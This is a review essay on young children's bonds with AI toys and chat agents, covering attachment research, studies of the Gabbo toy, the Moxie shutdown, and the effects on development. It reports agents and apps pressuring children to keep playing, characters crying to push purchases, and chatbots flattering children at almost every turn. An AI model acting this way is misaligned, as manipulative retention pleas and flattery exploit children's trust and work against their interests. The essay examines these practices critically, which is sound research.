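These questionnaires score "attachment" by the warmth a parent sees in a child. Bowlby used the word more narrowly, for a child's bond with someone the child turns to for comfort when frightened. A mother might truthfully report that Alexa soothes her son, because it plays him a lullaby every night, even though he calls for her when he wakes from a nightmare. He could score high on the questionnaire without being attached to Alexa in Bowlby's sense.

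Even within this research, attachment does not consistently emerge as a separate dimension. When researchers later questioned both parents and children about favorite characters, attachment merged with personification in the parents' answers and with friendship in the children's. Children also give up characters far more easily than they give up a parent. The Georgetown group has found that young children "break up" with characters they used to love.

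Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025), in *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?*, examined whether such questionnaires suit chat agents. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper, they reviewed 24 studies from 1976 to 2024 and found serious gaps. About half of the studies relied on parents' reports. Some questionnaires used the same questions across a wide range of ages, and most asked only about positive, friendship-like relationships with a single favorite. Researchers would find it hard to use these to describe a child who treats her toy as a pupil or a rival.

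Blake and colleagues also criticize researchers who measure parasocial interaction with a chat agent by counting how often the child uses it. Frequent use could reflect a habit rather than a bond. The summary lists better measures, including asking follow-up questions about whether the child is pretending and observing whether she turns to the agent for comfort. Observing comfort-seeking would come much closer to measuring attachment in the strict sense.

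Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that "parasocial" is the wrong word for chat agents. Horton and Wohl used it for performers who could not hear their audience, but a chat agent's reply depends on what the user just said, and the user's next remark depends on that reply. Banks counts this as reciprocity, defined so that it requires neither feelings nor intentions. Banks answers the objection that people merely project feelings onto machines by saying that people also project feelings onto dogs, and nobody calls a bond with a dog parasocial.

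Banks is right about how the conversations work, and this is a good reason not to reuse a television questionnaire unchanged. The comparison with dogs is less convincing, because a dog can miss a child who is away at school. Banks also relies on research showing that people who are close to a chat agent know it is a machine, but young children may know that too and still be wrong about whether it loves them. The dispute doesn't settle whether these bonds are attachments, which depends on what the child seeks from the agent.

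### Affection and anger toward the same toys

The best direct observations of preschoolers come from a 2026 University of Cambridge study. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a Curio plush toy, at children's centers in London. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. HotHardware's *AI Toys Under Fire Again As New Study Raises Serious Concerns* gives the children's ages as three to five.

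Children hugged and kissed Gabbo, a plush toy, and said they loved it. One suggested playing hide-and-seek, which the toy cannot do. That child may have misjudged its abilities or may have been pretending. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautions that the children's affection might likewise reflect their vivid imaginations. She also sees a risk that children will form an unhealthy relationship with a toy that, in a nursery practitioner's words, "they think loves them back, but doesn't."

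Gabbo responded badly to children's feelings. When a five-year-old said "I love you," it answered with "a friendly reminder" to keep to "the guidelines provided," probably because a safeguard against romantic talk didn't account for the speaker's age. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad," the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. When a child offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it. Several children became visibly frustrated because the toy didn't seem to be listening.

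In October 2025, at the University of Washington, Dangol and colleagues watched eight older children, aged 6 to 11, play with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. The children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology. At first they asked the toys for their names, birthdays and favorite colors, much as they might ask a new classmate. When a toy said that its favorite number was seven, three children squealed and a girl called Ivy in the paper hugged it. Ivy later wanted Gabbo's phone number so that it could talk to the children at any time, and was disappointed that it didn't have one.

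Then the toys stopped responding as the children wanted. They did not respond to interruptions, lost track of what a child had just asked for, and switched off only at the exact words "go to sleep." One boy tried "go to bed" and several variations before an adult helped, and complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." Children shook the toys, banged one on the head, and called them "ugly" and "dumb." One boy repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, which misheard him and began talking about rocks.

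| | Cambridge study | Washington study |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 14, aged 3 to 5 | 8, aged 6 to 11 |
| Toys | Gabbo | Gabbo, Grem and Grok |
| Setting | Children's centers, with parents | University design group, with other children and researchers |
| Activities | Play, then an interview with drawing | Play, comments on the toys, and comics about things going wrong |
| Affection | Hugs, kisses and "I love you" | A hug and friendly questions |
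| Frustration | Visible in several children | Insults, shaking, banging and talk of punishment |

The difference in age probably explains part of the contrast. A six-year-old has usually had more successful conversations than a three-year-old, and can notice sooner that a conversation with the toy is failing. The setting matters too, because children in a group can make one another laugh by insulting a toy, whereas a child playing beside a parent has less of an audience. The Washington children were also used to criticizing technology, and the comics asked them to imagine a toy forgetting a story or giving away a secret. Their anger in the comics was therefore partly a response to the task, but their insults during free play were unprompted.

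The two studies' findings also overlap more than the headlines suggest. Some of the Cambridge children were frustrated, and some of the Washington children were affectionate. Ivy showed both feelings, hugging a toy and joking about throwing one into the ocean. A child can like a toy and also be furious with it, as she can with a brother.

The toys' constant friendliness may have contributed to both reactions. Pilyoung Kim told Children and Screens, an organization concerned with digital media and child development, that ChatGPT complimented children in almost every turn of the storytelling sessions in her laboratory. Their faces lit up when it did. Parents were encouraging too, but they did not call every idea great. In Washington, the toys were just as pleasant to children who insulted them. When a boy told a toy he was smarter than it, the toy agreed that he was really smart, and he then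 called it fake. Dangol and colleagues think the lack of consequences encouraged the children to go further.

In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Aayushi Dangol warns parents that such toys could manipulate children into attachment. Her study recorded affection and hostility but did not test that possibility. Attachments usually take months to form, and the study consisted of two sessions, so a hug in the first hour isn't evidence of a bond, nor does an insult rule out one forming later.

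These results could also go out of date quickly, because much of the children's anger was about poor listening and rigid commands, which better speech recognition could fix. Malik and Joon, two of the boys, compared their toy unfavorably with Alexa, which they found faster and less likely to interrupt. Joon said an Alexa with a stuffed body would be fine. A toy that listened well might get the hugs without the banging, but Logan, another boy in the group, thought it was weird for a "stuffie" to know what 12 times 12 was.

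### Two months with a robot in preschool

Longer studies have mostly used robots that did not generate speech with a language model. In a 2019 study, Jacqueline Kory-Westlund and Cynthia Breazeal of MIT had 17 children aged four to six each play a storytelling game with a robot at their preschool in eight sessions over two months. For some children, the robot matched the difficulty of its stories to the child's language ability.

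The children copied more of the robot's language as the weeks went on, and those who copied more of its phrases scored higher on a vocabulary test at the end. The researchers also measured how closely each child's use of small words such as "and" or "the" resembled the robot's, a similarity that tends to grow between people who get on well. Both kinds of similarity increased when the robot matched its stories to the child.

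This shows change over time, so it is better evidence of a developing relationship than a single play session. But a child may copy a storyteller because the stories are good, and pupils pick up phrases from teachers they aren't particularly attached to. With 17 children split into two groups, a few unusual children could also have affected the comparison.

The same laboratory has tried to measure children's relationships with robots more directly. Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Young Children’s Long-term Relationships with Social Robots*, tested several measures with five- and six-year-olds. In one, the child showed how close she felt to the robot by choosing among pictures of two circles overlapping to different degrees. Another recorded what she told the robot about herself. *Measuring Children’s Long-Term Relationships*, a paper on the same problem, explains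 that children should reveal more as the relationship becomes closer, so researchers can compare how much a child says about herself at the start and some weeks later.

These measures suit friendship better than attachment. A five-year-old may tell a friend about her fear of spiders, yet run past that friend to her father when she sees one. The paper also suggests acting out short scenarios with children. A scenario about a frightening noise could come closer to testing attachment if researchers asked the child to choose among a parent, a friend and the robot, although her choice in a story may differ from what she does when she is afraid.

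### What a soft toy already does

Children have long loved toys that do not talk, so a child's love for an AI toy may have nothing to do with its language model. To learn how children's bonds with AI toys differ, researchers would have to compare them with bonds to ordinary soft toys. They already have a method for studying children's bonds with toys.

In an experiment published in 2008, Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine that appeared to copy objects. It was a conjuring trick, with an identical object hidden inside. Some of the children had an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy that they regularly slept with, and others brought a toy they merely liked. When the children had to choose between the original and the supposed copy, those with an attachment object were less willing to accept the copy. They wanted that particular object and not just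 its softness or smell, since they believed the copy was the same in every way.

In 2015, Nathalia Gjersoe, Hood and a colleague reported that children attribute more of a mental life to toys they are emotionally attached to. A child therefore doesn't need to hear a toy speak before she thinks it has feelings. This makes it less clear whether AI toys create bonds by seeming human. Talking may make a toy seem to have a mind, and the child may then grow fond of it. Or she may grow fond of it first, because it is soft and always there at bedtime, and then attribute a mind to it. To tell which came first, a study of AI toys would need to measure both the child's attachment and her beliefs about the toy's mind over several months.

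The copying machine raises a further question about AI toys, which is whether a child would consider the original to be the plush body, with its worn ear and familiar smell, or the character that the company's servers supply. If a parent replaces a lost Gabbo with an identical one and logs in to the same account, the new toy may have the same stored details, such as the child's birthday, but nobody knows whether a four-year-old would accept it as her Gabbo.

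One of the comics in the Washington study raised this problem by showing a parent repair a damaged AI toy, whose voice then comes out of a different plush toy. The findings Dangol and colleagues describe concern other comics, such as the one in which a toy reveals a secret. Researchers could learn more by adapting Hood and Bloom's trick, asking some children to choose between their toy's old body and a copy, and others to choose between its old character and a new one in the same body. A child who would give up the body but not the character has a different kind of bond from one who wants the old toy back and doesn't care whether it talks.

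### When the Moxie robot shut down

Something close to the second half of that experiment began in December 2024, when the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after an investment fell through. Embodied made Moxie, a robot that cost about $800 and was meant for children from roughly five to ten. Moxie presented itself as a friend and helped them practice social skills. It needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so its owners stood to lose the character but keep the robot's body.

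Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain to their children that its robot, Moxie, would stop talking. Some parents posted videos of children crying at the news. The company later offered software that let owners with the necessary skills run Moxie from their own computers, so some families could keep it working.

The videos are the most vivid evidence that losing a chat agent can distress a child. But they rest on parents' accounts, and parents are more likely to share a video of a sobbing child than of one who is not upset. No one counted how many children were upset or followed them to see how long the distress lasted. Some of these children were also older than eight.

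How children learned of the shutdown probably affected their reactions. A parent who gently explains that a friend has to go away is telling the child to expect a loss, and the parent's face shows that it is serious. Children also cry when a tablet breaks or a favorite program ends. To distinguish grief for Moxie from disappointment over a lost activity, researchers would have needed to know what the children did in the following weeks. A child who missed Moxie itself might keep talking to the silent robot or refuse another one, while a child who missed the activity should cheer up after finding something else as entertaining.

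### The evidence for each of the four marks

Research on the youngest children barely addresses these questions. *A scoping review of children’s play with GenAI toys* identified seven studies of toys for children aged five and under from 346 search results. The studies dealt mainly with teaching children about AI, designing toys and users' experiences, and the review found little or no evidence on how the toys affect development or mental health. Any evidence of the four marks of attachment therefore has to come from behavior that researchers or parents recorded for other reasons.

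The evidence suggests proximity maintenance but does not show it. Children held and hugged Gabbo, and Ivy wanted the toy to be able to reach her at any time. But the researchers had provided the toys for the children to play with, so being close to them was part of the activity. Better evidence would be a child at home carrying the toy from room to room and wanting it nearer when she is uneasy. The preschool version of the Comfortable Interpersonal Distance scale, which the robot researchers considered using, measures how close a child likes to be to someone. Testing the child both when she is calm and when she is a little worried would make it a closer measure of what Bowlby meant by proximity maintenance.

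The three-year-old who told Gabbo "I'm sad" provides the closest thing to evidence of a safe haven. If she was asking for comfort, she did what an attached child does. But she may have been playing or checking what the toy would say, and we can't tell which from a single remark. Goodacre worries that children may tell such toys about their feelings instead of a grown-up, but the study didn't measure whether they do.

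Gabbo's cheerful reply doesn't rule out attachment either, since children can become attached to parents who respond badly to distress. But infants can't choose their parents, while a three-year-old whose toy talks about fun when she is sad can go to her mother instead. A test of whether the toy is a safe haven would have to give her that choice. After a small upset, such as her block tower falling, researchers could record whether she goes first to the parent, the AI toy or a familiar soft toy.

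Some behavior that looks like attachment is closer to caregiving, in which the child gives protection rather than seeking it. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a five-year-old who began searching the house for a charger after an AI toy ran out of battery and told him to find one. The boy was looking after the toy, much as children feed dolls and put bears to bed. Caring for a toy can create a strong bond, but it doesn't show that he would go to the toy when he was afraid.

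Nobody has studied whether a chat agent can serve as a secure base, but the experiment would be fairly simple, because Richard Passman and Paul Weisberg did something similar with blankets in 1975. They brought very young children into an unfamiliar room and found that those attached to a blanket played and explored about as well with it as other children did with their mothers. A favorite toy did not have the same effect. Researchers could repeat this with an AI toy that each child has owned for several months, switched on for some children and off for others. If both groups explored equally, the conversation would be adding nothing to the confidence the children got from the plush body.

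Children's reactions to Moxie's shutdown suggest separation distress, but the evidence is too selective to establish it. A proper test would examine whether a child protests when the agent is away, calms down when it returns, and refuses a substitute. Some AI toys regularly create such separations because they stop working after a monthly limit. Researchers could compare a child's reaction to these cutoffs with her reaction when a parent turns off the television, though they would also have to distinguish missing the toy from resenting the limit.

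Common Sense Media's statement that AI toys "create emotional attachment" is plausible if attachment means fondness. There is some suggestive evidence for three of the four marks of attachment in the strict sense, but it comes from different children using different machines, and there is no evidence for the fourth. To show an attachment in this sense, researchers would have to find all four marks in the same child toward the same agent.

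## Does time with a chat agent help or harm a child's development?

Preschoolers understand a story better when a chat agent asks them questions about it, and one small study suggests that a storytelling robot can teach them new words. Nobody yet knows whether months of conversation with a companion toy help or harm a young child. Critics mostly worry that the toy will take up time the child would have spent with people, or that it will give her the wrong idea of what people are like.

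### Displacement and altered expectations

According to the displacement hypothesis, a chat agent does harm by taking time away from talking and playing with people. The main loss would be "serve and return," which the Harvard Center on the Developing Child describes as an exchange in which an adult responds to a young child's sounds, gestures or crying, such as with eye contact, words or a hug. The center explains that these exchanges build neural connections needed for language and social skills, and that a persistent lack of them can set off a harmful stress response. But this warning is about children whose caregivers often fail to respond, and a child with attentive parents who spends 20 minutes a day with a talking toy is in a very different position.

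The harm also depends on which activity the toy replaces. Suppose a mother and her four-year-old exchange four turns a minute when they talk. The child loses 120 turns with her mother if half an hour with a toy replaces their conversation over dinner, but none if it replaces a cartoon. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, treats the 75% of teenagers who use AI for companionship as a sign that chatbots reduce time with peers, but that figure doesn't measure what the teenagers would otherwise have been doing.

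A talking toy might also displace the child's own pretend play. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and that AI toys often break this rule.

The altered-expectation hypothesis is that a child whose toy is always available and agrees with everything she says may come to expect the same of her friends. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* reports a related warning that the psychologist Mitchell Prinstein gave in testimony to a US Senate committee for the American Psychological Association. He said that children who form their first models of relationships with an algorithm designed for engagement could become deeply confused about sentience and emotion.

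Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who gives deaf children cochlear implants, has developed this argument furthest. According to Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), she began studying how caregivers talk with children because some of her patients learned to understand speech easily after surgery while others struggled. In *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids*, Suskind (2025) argues that children grow through "mismatches and repairs." When a father misunderstands his daughter, and she protests and they make up, she practices handling frustration and learns that a relationship can survive a quarrel. She doesn't get this practice from a toy that always gives in.

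The psychologist Edward Tronick found that even mothers and babies who get on well are often out of step, and that they usually recover quickly. This gives some support to the idea that repairing these mismatches is important, but it doesn't show that time with an agreeable partner undoes what a child learns from her family. Many children already have agreeable partners, such as dolls and doting grandparents, and still learn that other children won't always give in.

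Suskind also compares AI companions to one of the first infant formulas, which the chemist Justus von Liebig devised in the 19th century. A physician tested it on four newborns, and all died within days. The comparison is a good reason to test substitutes for human care before selling them widely, but it is not evidence that a talking toy lacks something as vital as a nutrient.

Interactions with the toys now on sale are also far from smooth, and they frustrated children in the Washington and Cambridge studies. The University of Washington reports that children were even disappointed when the toys did not react to tickling. These children had many mismatches with the toys but few repairs, because the toys rarely detected that anything had gone wrong. A child might learn from this that she can insult a partner without consequences. She might equally conclude that toys are nothing like friends,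 and her expectations of people would then stay the same.

The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| | Displacement | Altered expectations |
|---|---|---|
| What should change | How much the child talks and plays with people | What she expects of people and how she treats them |
| How to measure it | Record whole days at home before and after the toy arrives | Watch how she handles a quarrel with a playmate, and ask her what a good friend does |
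| What should make it worse | More time with the agent | A more agreeable agent |
| What would count against it | She talks to people as much as before because the toy replaced television | She quarrels and makes up just as children without the toy do |

An experiment could test whether chat agents harm children only by taking time from other activities or also by changing what children expect of playmates. Researchers would give families the same toy with the same daily time limit, but some toys would always agree with the child and others would sometimes say no. If lost time were the only problem, the two groups should turn out alike, but if expectations mattered, the children with the agreeable toy should have more trouble with playmates.

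### Asking questions during a story

The best evidence that chat agents can help young children comes from dialogic reading, in which an adult reads a story aloud, asks the child about it and responds to her answers. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) tested whether a machine could do this by randomly assigning 117 American children aged three to six to hear a picture book from either a Google Home Mini smart speaker or an adult. For half of the children in each group, the reader also asked nine questions, such as what the bears in the story had broken, and explained the answers. Both the speaker and the adult followed a script.

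Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and then the children took a comprehension test scored out of 23. The researchers also filmed the sessions, split the video into five-second segments, and counted how many contained talk about the story.

| Reader | Questions? | Average test score | Segments with talk about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | Yes | 11.6 | 13% |
| Smart speaker | No | 8.7 | 3% |
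| Adult | Yes | 11.2 | 18% |
| Adult | No | 9.9 | 9% |

After adjusting for age, vocabulary and experience with voice technology, the researchers found that questions raised comprehension by 0.51 standard deviations, or roughly two and a half points. Comprehension was an estimated 0.14 standard deviations lower when the reader was a speaker rather than an adult. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but with a standard error of 0.12, the result is also compatible with a disadvantage of nearly 0.4. The experiment clearly shows that the speaker's questions helped, but it doesn't establish that the speaker was as good as a person.

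The script also limited the adults' replies. If a child mentioned a seashell she had found on holiday, the adult was supposed to acknowledge the remark and not extend the conversation, whereas a parent might have asked where she found it. Even so, children talked about the story less with the speaker than with the adult. The gap was wider in Kim and colleagues' storytelling sessions, where children took far fewer turns with an AI character than with a parent.

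Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same design in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing who were nearly six on average. The chatbot's questions improved story comprehension and word learning about as much as a person's did, but the gain in comprehension depended on how good the child's language already was.

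That is a reason to doubt that such agents will close gaps between children. Xu and colleagues suggest that smart speakers could help families with little time or few resources for this kind of reading. But half the children in their experiment had vocabularies at or above the 83rd percentile for their age, so the experiment provides little evidence about children who are behind.

Story questions also work in other media. Xu, Vigil and colleagues (2022) found benefits when an on-screen character responded to the child (*Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement*).

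An agent can also join a conversation between parent and child without replacing it. In *What color are the fish's scales?*, Lin, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2022) gave 18 families with children aged four to six an app featuring Floppy, a cartoon rabbit. The parent read a printed book aloud, and when the app recognized certain words, Floppy asked a question about that page. Over four to six weeks, the app recorded 189 conversations, and Floppy's questions started 125 of them. Parents led 63% of all the conversations, often by repeating or rewording the question, while Floppy led 14%.

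The displacement hypothesis predicts the opposite, but the study had no comparison group of families reading without the rabbit, so some of those conversations might have happened anyway. More than half of the parents also said their child had formed an emotional connection with Floppy, so children can grow fond of even an agent with a narrow purpose and very limited conversation.

### Language models as storytellers and tutors

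In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a robot that uses a language model to tell stories into the homes of ten American children aged four to six for eight days. Parents chose four words for the robot to teach, such as "gumption" or "sympathy," and themes their child liked. The robot built each story around one of the words, then asked the child questions about it. Children heard 14 stories on average, each in a session of about six minutes.

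By the end, the children recognized an average of 2.6 more of their four words than at the start. They also used about one more word per turn in the second half of the study than in the first. Parents heard some of the new words outside the sessions. One boy called himself "clumsy" when a toy he was building fell apart.

The study had no comparison group. Parents had picked the words and knew the researchers would test them, so some may have used the words more often themselves. The average child spent less than an hour and a half with the robot in total, and parents started about twice as many sessions as children did (34 versus 16, according to their diaries). The study therefore shows that a language model can be part of a successful word lesson, but not how much the robot added to what the parents did.

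It also gives a small glimpse of how displacement could happen. The robot could not tell speakers apart, so some families hushed siblings, sent them to play elsewhere, or moved the robot from the living room to a bedroom. In other sessions, siblings joined in and whispered answers. How well a chat agent handles several voices may partly determine whether it brings family members together or separates them.

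One four-year-old said he disliked the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me." The robot had misheard his request for another story and said goodbye, and on the last day it told only a farewell story. The boy took the mistake as a rejection, whereas an adult would probably have blamed the software.

Children's enthusiasm is a poor guide to how much they learn. Antony and colleagues cite an experiment in which, over two sessions, children aged four to six learned about as much from a robot as from an adult or a tablet, although they strongly preferred the robot. In a two-month study, however, preschoolers who used a robot improved more in storytelling and word recognition than those who used a tablet program.

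*Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes TalBot, a language game for a robot that uses ChatGPT. A Finnish team developed it with seven educators and 13 children, aged about six, who had language difficulties. If a child changed the subject, the language model steered the conversation back to the game, partly to protect the child's privacy. The paper is about design, so it doesn't show whether the children's language improved.

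All these agents had a limited task. The smart speaker read one book, TalBot kept to its game, and the storytelling robot told at most four stories a day. An AI toy sold as a best friend has no such task. A maker that cites the reading experiments as proof that its toy is educational would need to show that children learn from the open-ended chat it sells.

### Loneliness and dependence in adults

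The largest experiment on possible harm involved adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the MIT and OpenAI study that informed OpenAI's internal debate over prompting users to take breaks. They asked 981 people, whose average age was 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

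People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But the researchers randomized the kind of conversation, not the amount, so a bad month might have led someone to use the chatbot more. Most people also used it very little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

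On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socializing slightly less. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People given the expressive voice talked to the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. Unexpectedly, they were less dependent on it than text users who spent the same amount of time. This doesn't settle whether an expressive voice is safer, because the voice seems to have affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal use loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The results do suggest that an agent can be more engaging without making every user more dependent.

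These findings don't transfer directly to a four-year-old. The adults rated their own loneliness on a questionnaire, which a child that age could not do reliably. Most of them could decide whom to see in the evening, whereas parents and preschools decide much of a young child's day, so a girl who loves her toy may see just as many people as before. On the other hand, adults can compare a chatbot with the many friends they have known. A young child is still learning what a friend is, and Suskind argues that this could make the child more vulnerable. In the experiment, older participants became more dependent than younger ones, but a trend among adults can't be extended to four-year-olds.

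### The missing long-term studies

No published study appears to have followed young children with a language-model companion for months and measured how their language, friendships or family relationships changed. Dangol and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both note that their studies were too short to show how children's expectations develop over time. The two-month preschool study of a storytelling robot included only 17 children, and the robot did not use a language model. Researchers who lent a reading robot to 20 families in 2021 returned in 2025, but they mainly studied what had happened to the robot.

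Policy documents also rarely cover the subject. The Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 reports, white papers and policy briefs on children and AI from 2020 to 2025. A Brookings commentary with a co-author from the lab reports that only 5.26% of the material examined how AI affects relationship formation and attachment, which would be two documents out of 38. The commentary calls the material "published research," but the lab reviewed what organizations wrote about AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many scientific studies exist.

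### Disabled, language-learning and lonely children

Some children have more to gain than others from interacting with a machine. HealthDay's *Robot Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026) reports on two randomized trials, one with 69 autistic children who were about four on average and one with 63 who were about six. In therapy, the children practiced skills such as imitation and taking turns. In the first trial, 12 sessions with a robot in a clinic worked as well as conventional treatment. The second trial tested robots under everyday conditions, and the researchers also considered its results favorable.

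Such skills matter to a child at home mainly if they carry over to people. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which 12 autistic participants spent 30 days with Jibo, a robot that modeled eye contact and shared attention. Afterwards, the participants made more eye contact and started more conversations. But in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng (2026) observed autistic children after taking away a robot they had used at home, and found little transfer to real life despite high engagement. Differences between the robots or the children could explain the conflicting results, and both studies are too limited to settle the matter. They do show why hours of happy use are a bad measure of success for autistic children.

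Children who are learning a second language may benefit when an agent helps their parents take part. *The Role of Bilingual Discussion Prompts in Shared E-Book Reading* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of an e-book in which a character asked questions in two languages. Children spoke more English and took a more active part in telling the story. Their parents were helping too, so the trial doesn't show whether children would benefit from using the e-book alone.

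Chat agents could plausibly benefit lonely young children, but no trials have tested this. Time with an agent should do less harm to a girl with no playmates nearby, at least at first, because it displaces less time with friends. Children may also find it less intimidating to talk to a machine. In Chicago Magazine's *How to Human-Raise Your Children* (2026), Suskind welcomes a colleague's finding that children are less anxious when they practice reading to a robot, and objects only if they never go on to read to people. A fair test would check whether shy children who practiced with an agent later played more with other children.

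Suskind also fears that human contact could become a luxury, with busy or poorer families relying on cheap machines. The December 2025 poll of American parents makes this fear plausible, since lower-income households were the most interested in buying an AI toy. But what the toy would replace varies by home. For a child whose mother works evenings, it might replace television or playing with an older brother.

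## Does retention-seeking exploit young children in particular?

A chat agent could take unfair advantage of a child without doing her any measurable harm. The campaign group Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, endorsed by dozens of organizations and child-development experts, says that AI toys "prey on children's trust" and that manipulative design could make it harder for young children to stop playing. Whether these toys exploit young children depends on what exploitation means and on several claims about young children, some with much better evidence than others.

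### What counts as exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. A chess player can fairly take advantage of a gap in an opponent's defense because both players agreed to a game in which each looks for the other's weaknesses, but a four-year-old talking to a toy has made no such agreement. For chat agents, a workable definition of exploitation is gaining by acting on another person's weakness in a way that bypasses her judgment or works against her interests. The company is the party that gains, since a toy has nothing to gain.

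Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation has to harm anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joel Feinberg, who held that it can occur without harm and even with the person's fully voluntary consent, and Stephen Munzer, who held that it requires serious harm. A toy that delays a child's dinner by a minute does not exploit the child under Munzer's definition, but it might under Feinberg's, which is closer to the working definition above.

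A company may also never have meant its toy to plead. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception doesn't require intention. For example, most peppered moths in polluted areas became black, which hides them from predators, though nobody planned the disguise. Some people with dementia believe that a doll is a real baby, although its maker only meant to sell a toy. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper instead define deception as creating false beliefs on purpose, and they consider it wrong in robotics only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for selfish ends. The Sharkeys would judge a robot by its likely effects, whatever its designers intended.

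If lonely-sounding replies keep people talking, training for engagement can make those replies more common without anyone at the company choosing them. A child who hears one is deceived whether or not anyone intended it, and the European Union's ban on AI systems that exploit people's age covers effects as well as aims. The company's blame, however, depends on what it knows. A company that doesn't know its toy gives children such replies is careless at most, but one that hears them in a recording and keeps them because children come back is knowingly profiting from them.

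### Six premises

The argument that retention-seeking exploits young children in particular has six premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some chat agents try to keep users from leaving. | Strong for adult companion apps, limited for AI toys |
| 2 | Young children tend to think such agents have feelings. | Fair, but mostly from robots and small samples |
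| 3 | Young children are poor at recognizing attempts to persuade them. | Strong for advertising, missing for pleas from a toy |
| 4 | They find it hard to stop a rewarding activity. | Mixed |
| 5 | A plea to stay therefore moves them more than it moves an adult. | No direct evidence |
| 6 | The maker gains when they stay, and the child does not. | Plausible, but poorly documented |

The audits of companion apps and AI toys support the first premise, but in those audits adults or software posed as the users. For preschoolers, the best evidence comes from scripted apps. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022) examined 133 of the apps most used by 160 American children aged three to five. In a quarter of the apps, a character pressured the player to continue or disapproved of stopping, and 71% of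 the children used at least one such app. In *My Talking Tom 2*, a cat asked "Do you want to give up?" when the player declined the next level. Another app notified absent players that "people are protesting your absence!"

Adult researchers played the apps, so these figures show how common the pressure was but not whether it worked on children. The team also picked the apps children used longest, expecting manipulation to be easier to find there, so it may be less common in children's apps generally.

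The second premise rests on the interviews in which many young children said that a robot or chatbot could feel, though some of them may have been pretending.

### Recognizing persuasion

Persuasion knowledge, the understanding that someone is trying to influence you, develops slowly. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes knowing that an advertiser wants to sell something from knowing that the advertiser is trying to change what you think of it. The review includes an Australian study of 594 children aged 4 to 12 who saw a McDonald's commercial. Both kinds of understanding increased with age, but only 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds showed that they knew the advertiser was trying to change what they thought.

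Children under about six to eight cannot tell advertising from the content around it, according to earlier research cited in *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019). The 2019 study found advertising in 95% of 135 apps marketed to or played by children aged five and under. Some characters looked disappointed when the player didn't choose a locked item. In PBS's *Advertising in Kids Apps*, one of the researchers recalls a character that started crying if the user didn't click on a purchase. A three-year-old would probably see a sad friend and not recognize the sales pitch.

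A toy's plea differs from an advertisement in that the child understands the toy is asking her to stay. But she is likely to miss that a company may benefit if she stays, because working that out requires knowing something about subscriptions and usage figures. Nobody seems to have asked young children why a toy would try to keep them playing.

Recognizing a persuasive tactic might not protect young children much. A review by Packer and colleagues, which focused on ages 6 to 17, found that young people who understood advertising better were no more protected from its effect on their attitudes. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025) cites a study in which children aged 7 to 14 often recognized deceptive designs and felt more harmed by them as a result. If a tactic still works on older children who recognize it, a preschooler's failure to recognize it can't explain much of her vulnerability. This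 weakens the claim that young children are a special case, though it doesn't excuse the tactic.

### Stopping

Preschoolers stop using screens more easily than their parents tend to think. University of Washington's *Two minute warnings make kids screen time tantrums worse* (2016) describes a study in which 28 families with children aged one to five kept a diary of their screen time for two weeks. When screen time ended, children reacted badly 22% of the time, neutrally 59% and positively 19%. A quarter of the sessions ended because the child lost interest.

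How a session ended made a large difference. Children found it easier to stop at a natural break, such as the end of a video, and parents blamed autoplay for many of their conflicts over stopping. A two-minute warning from a parent made children more upset, even after the researchers tried to account for parents giving warnings when they expected trouble.

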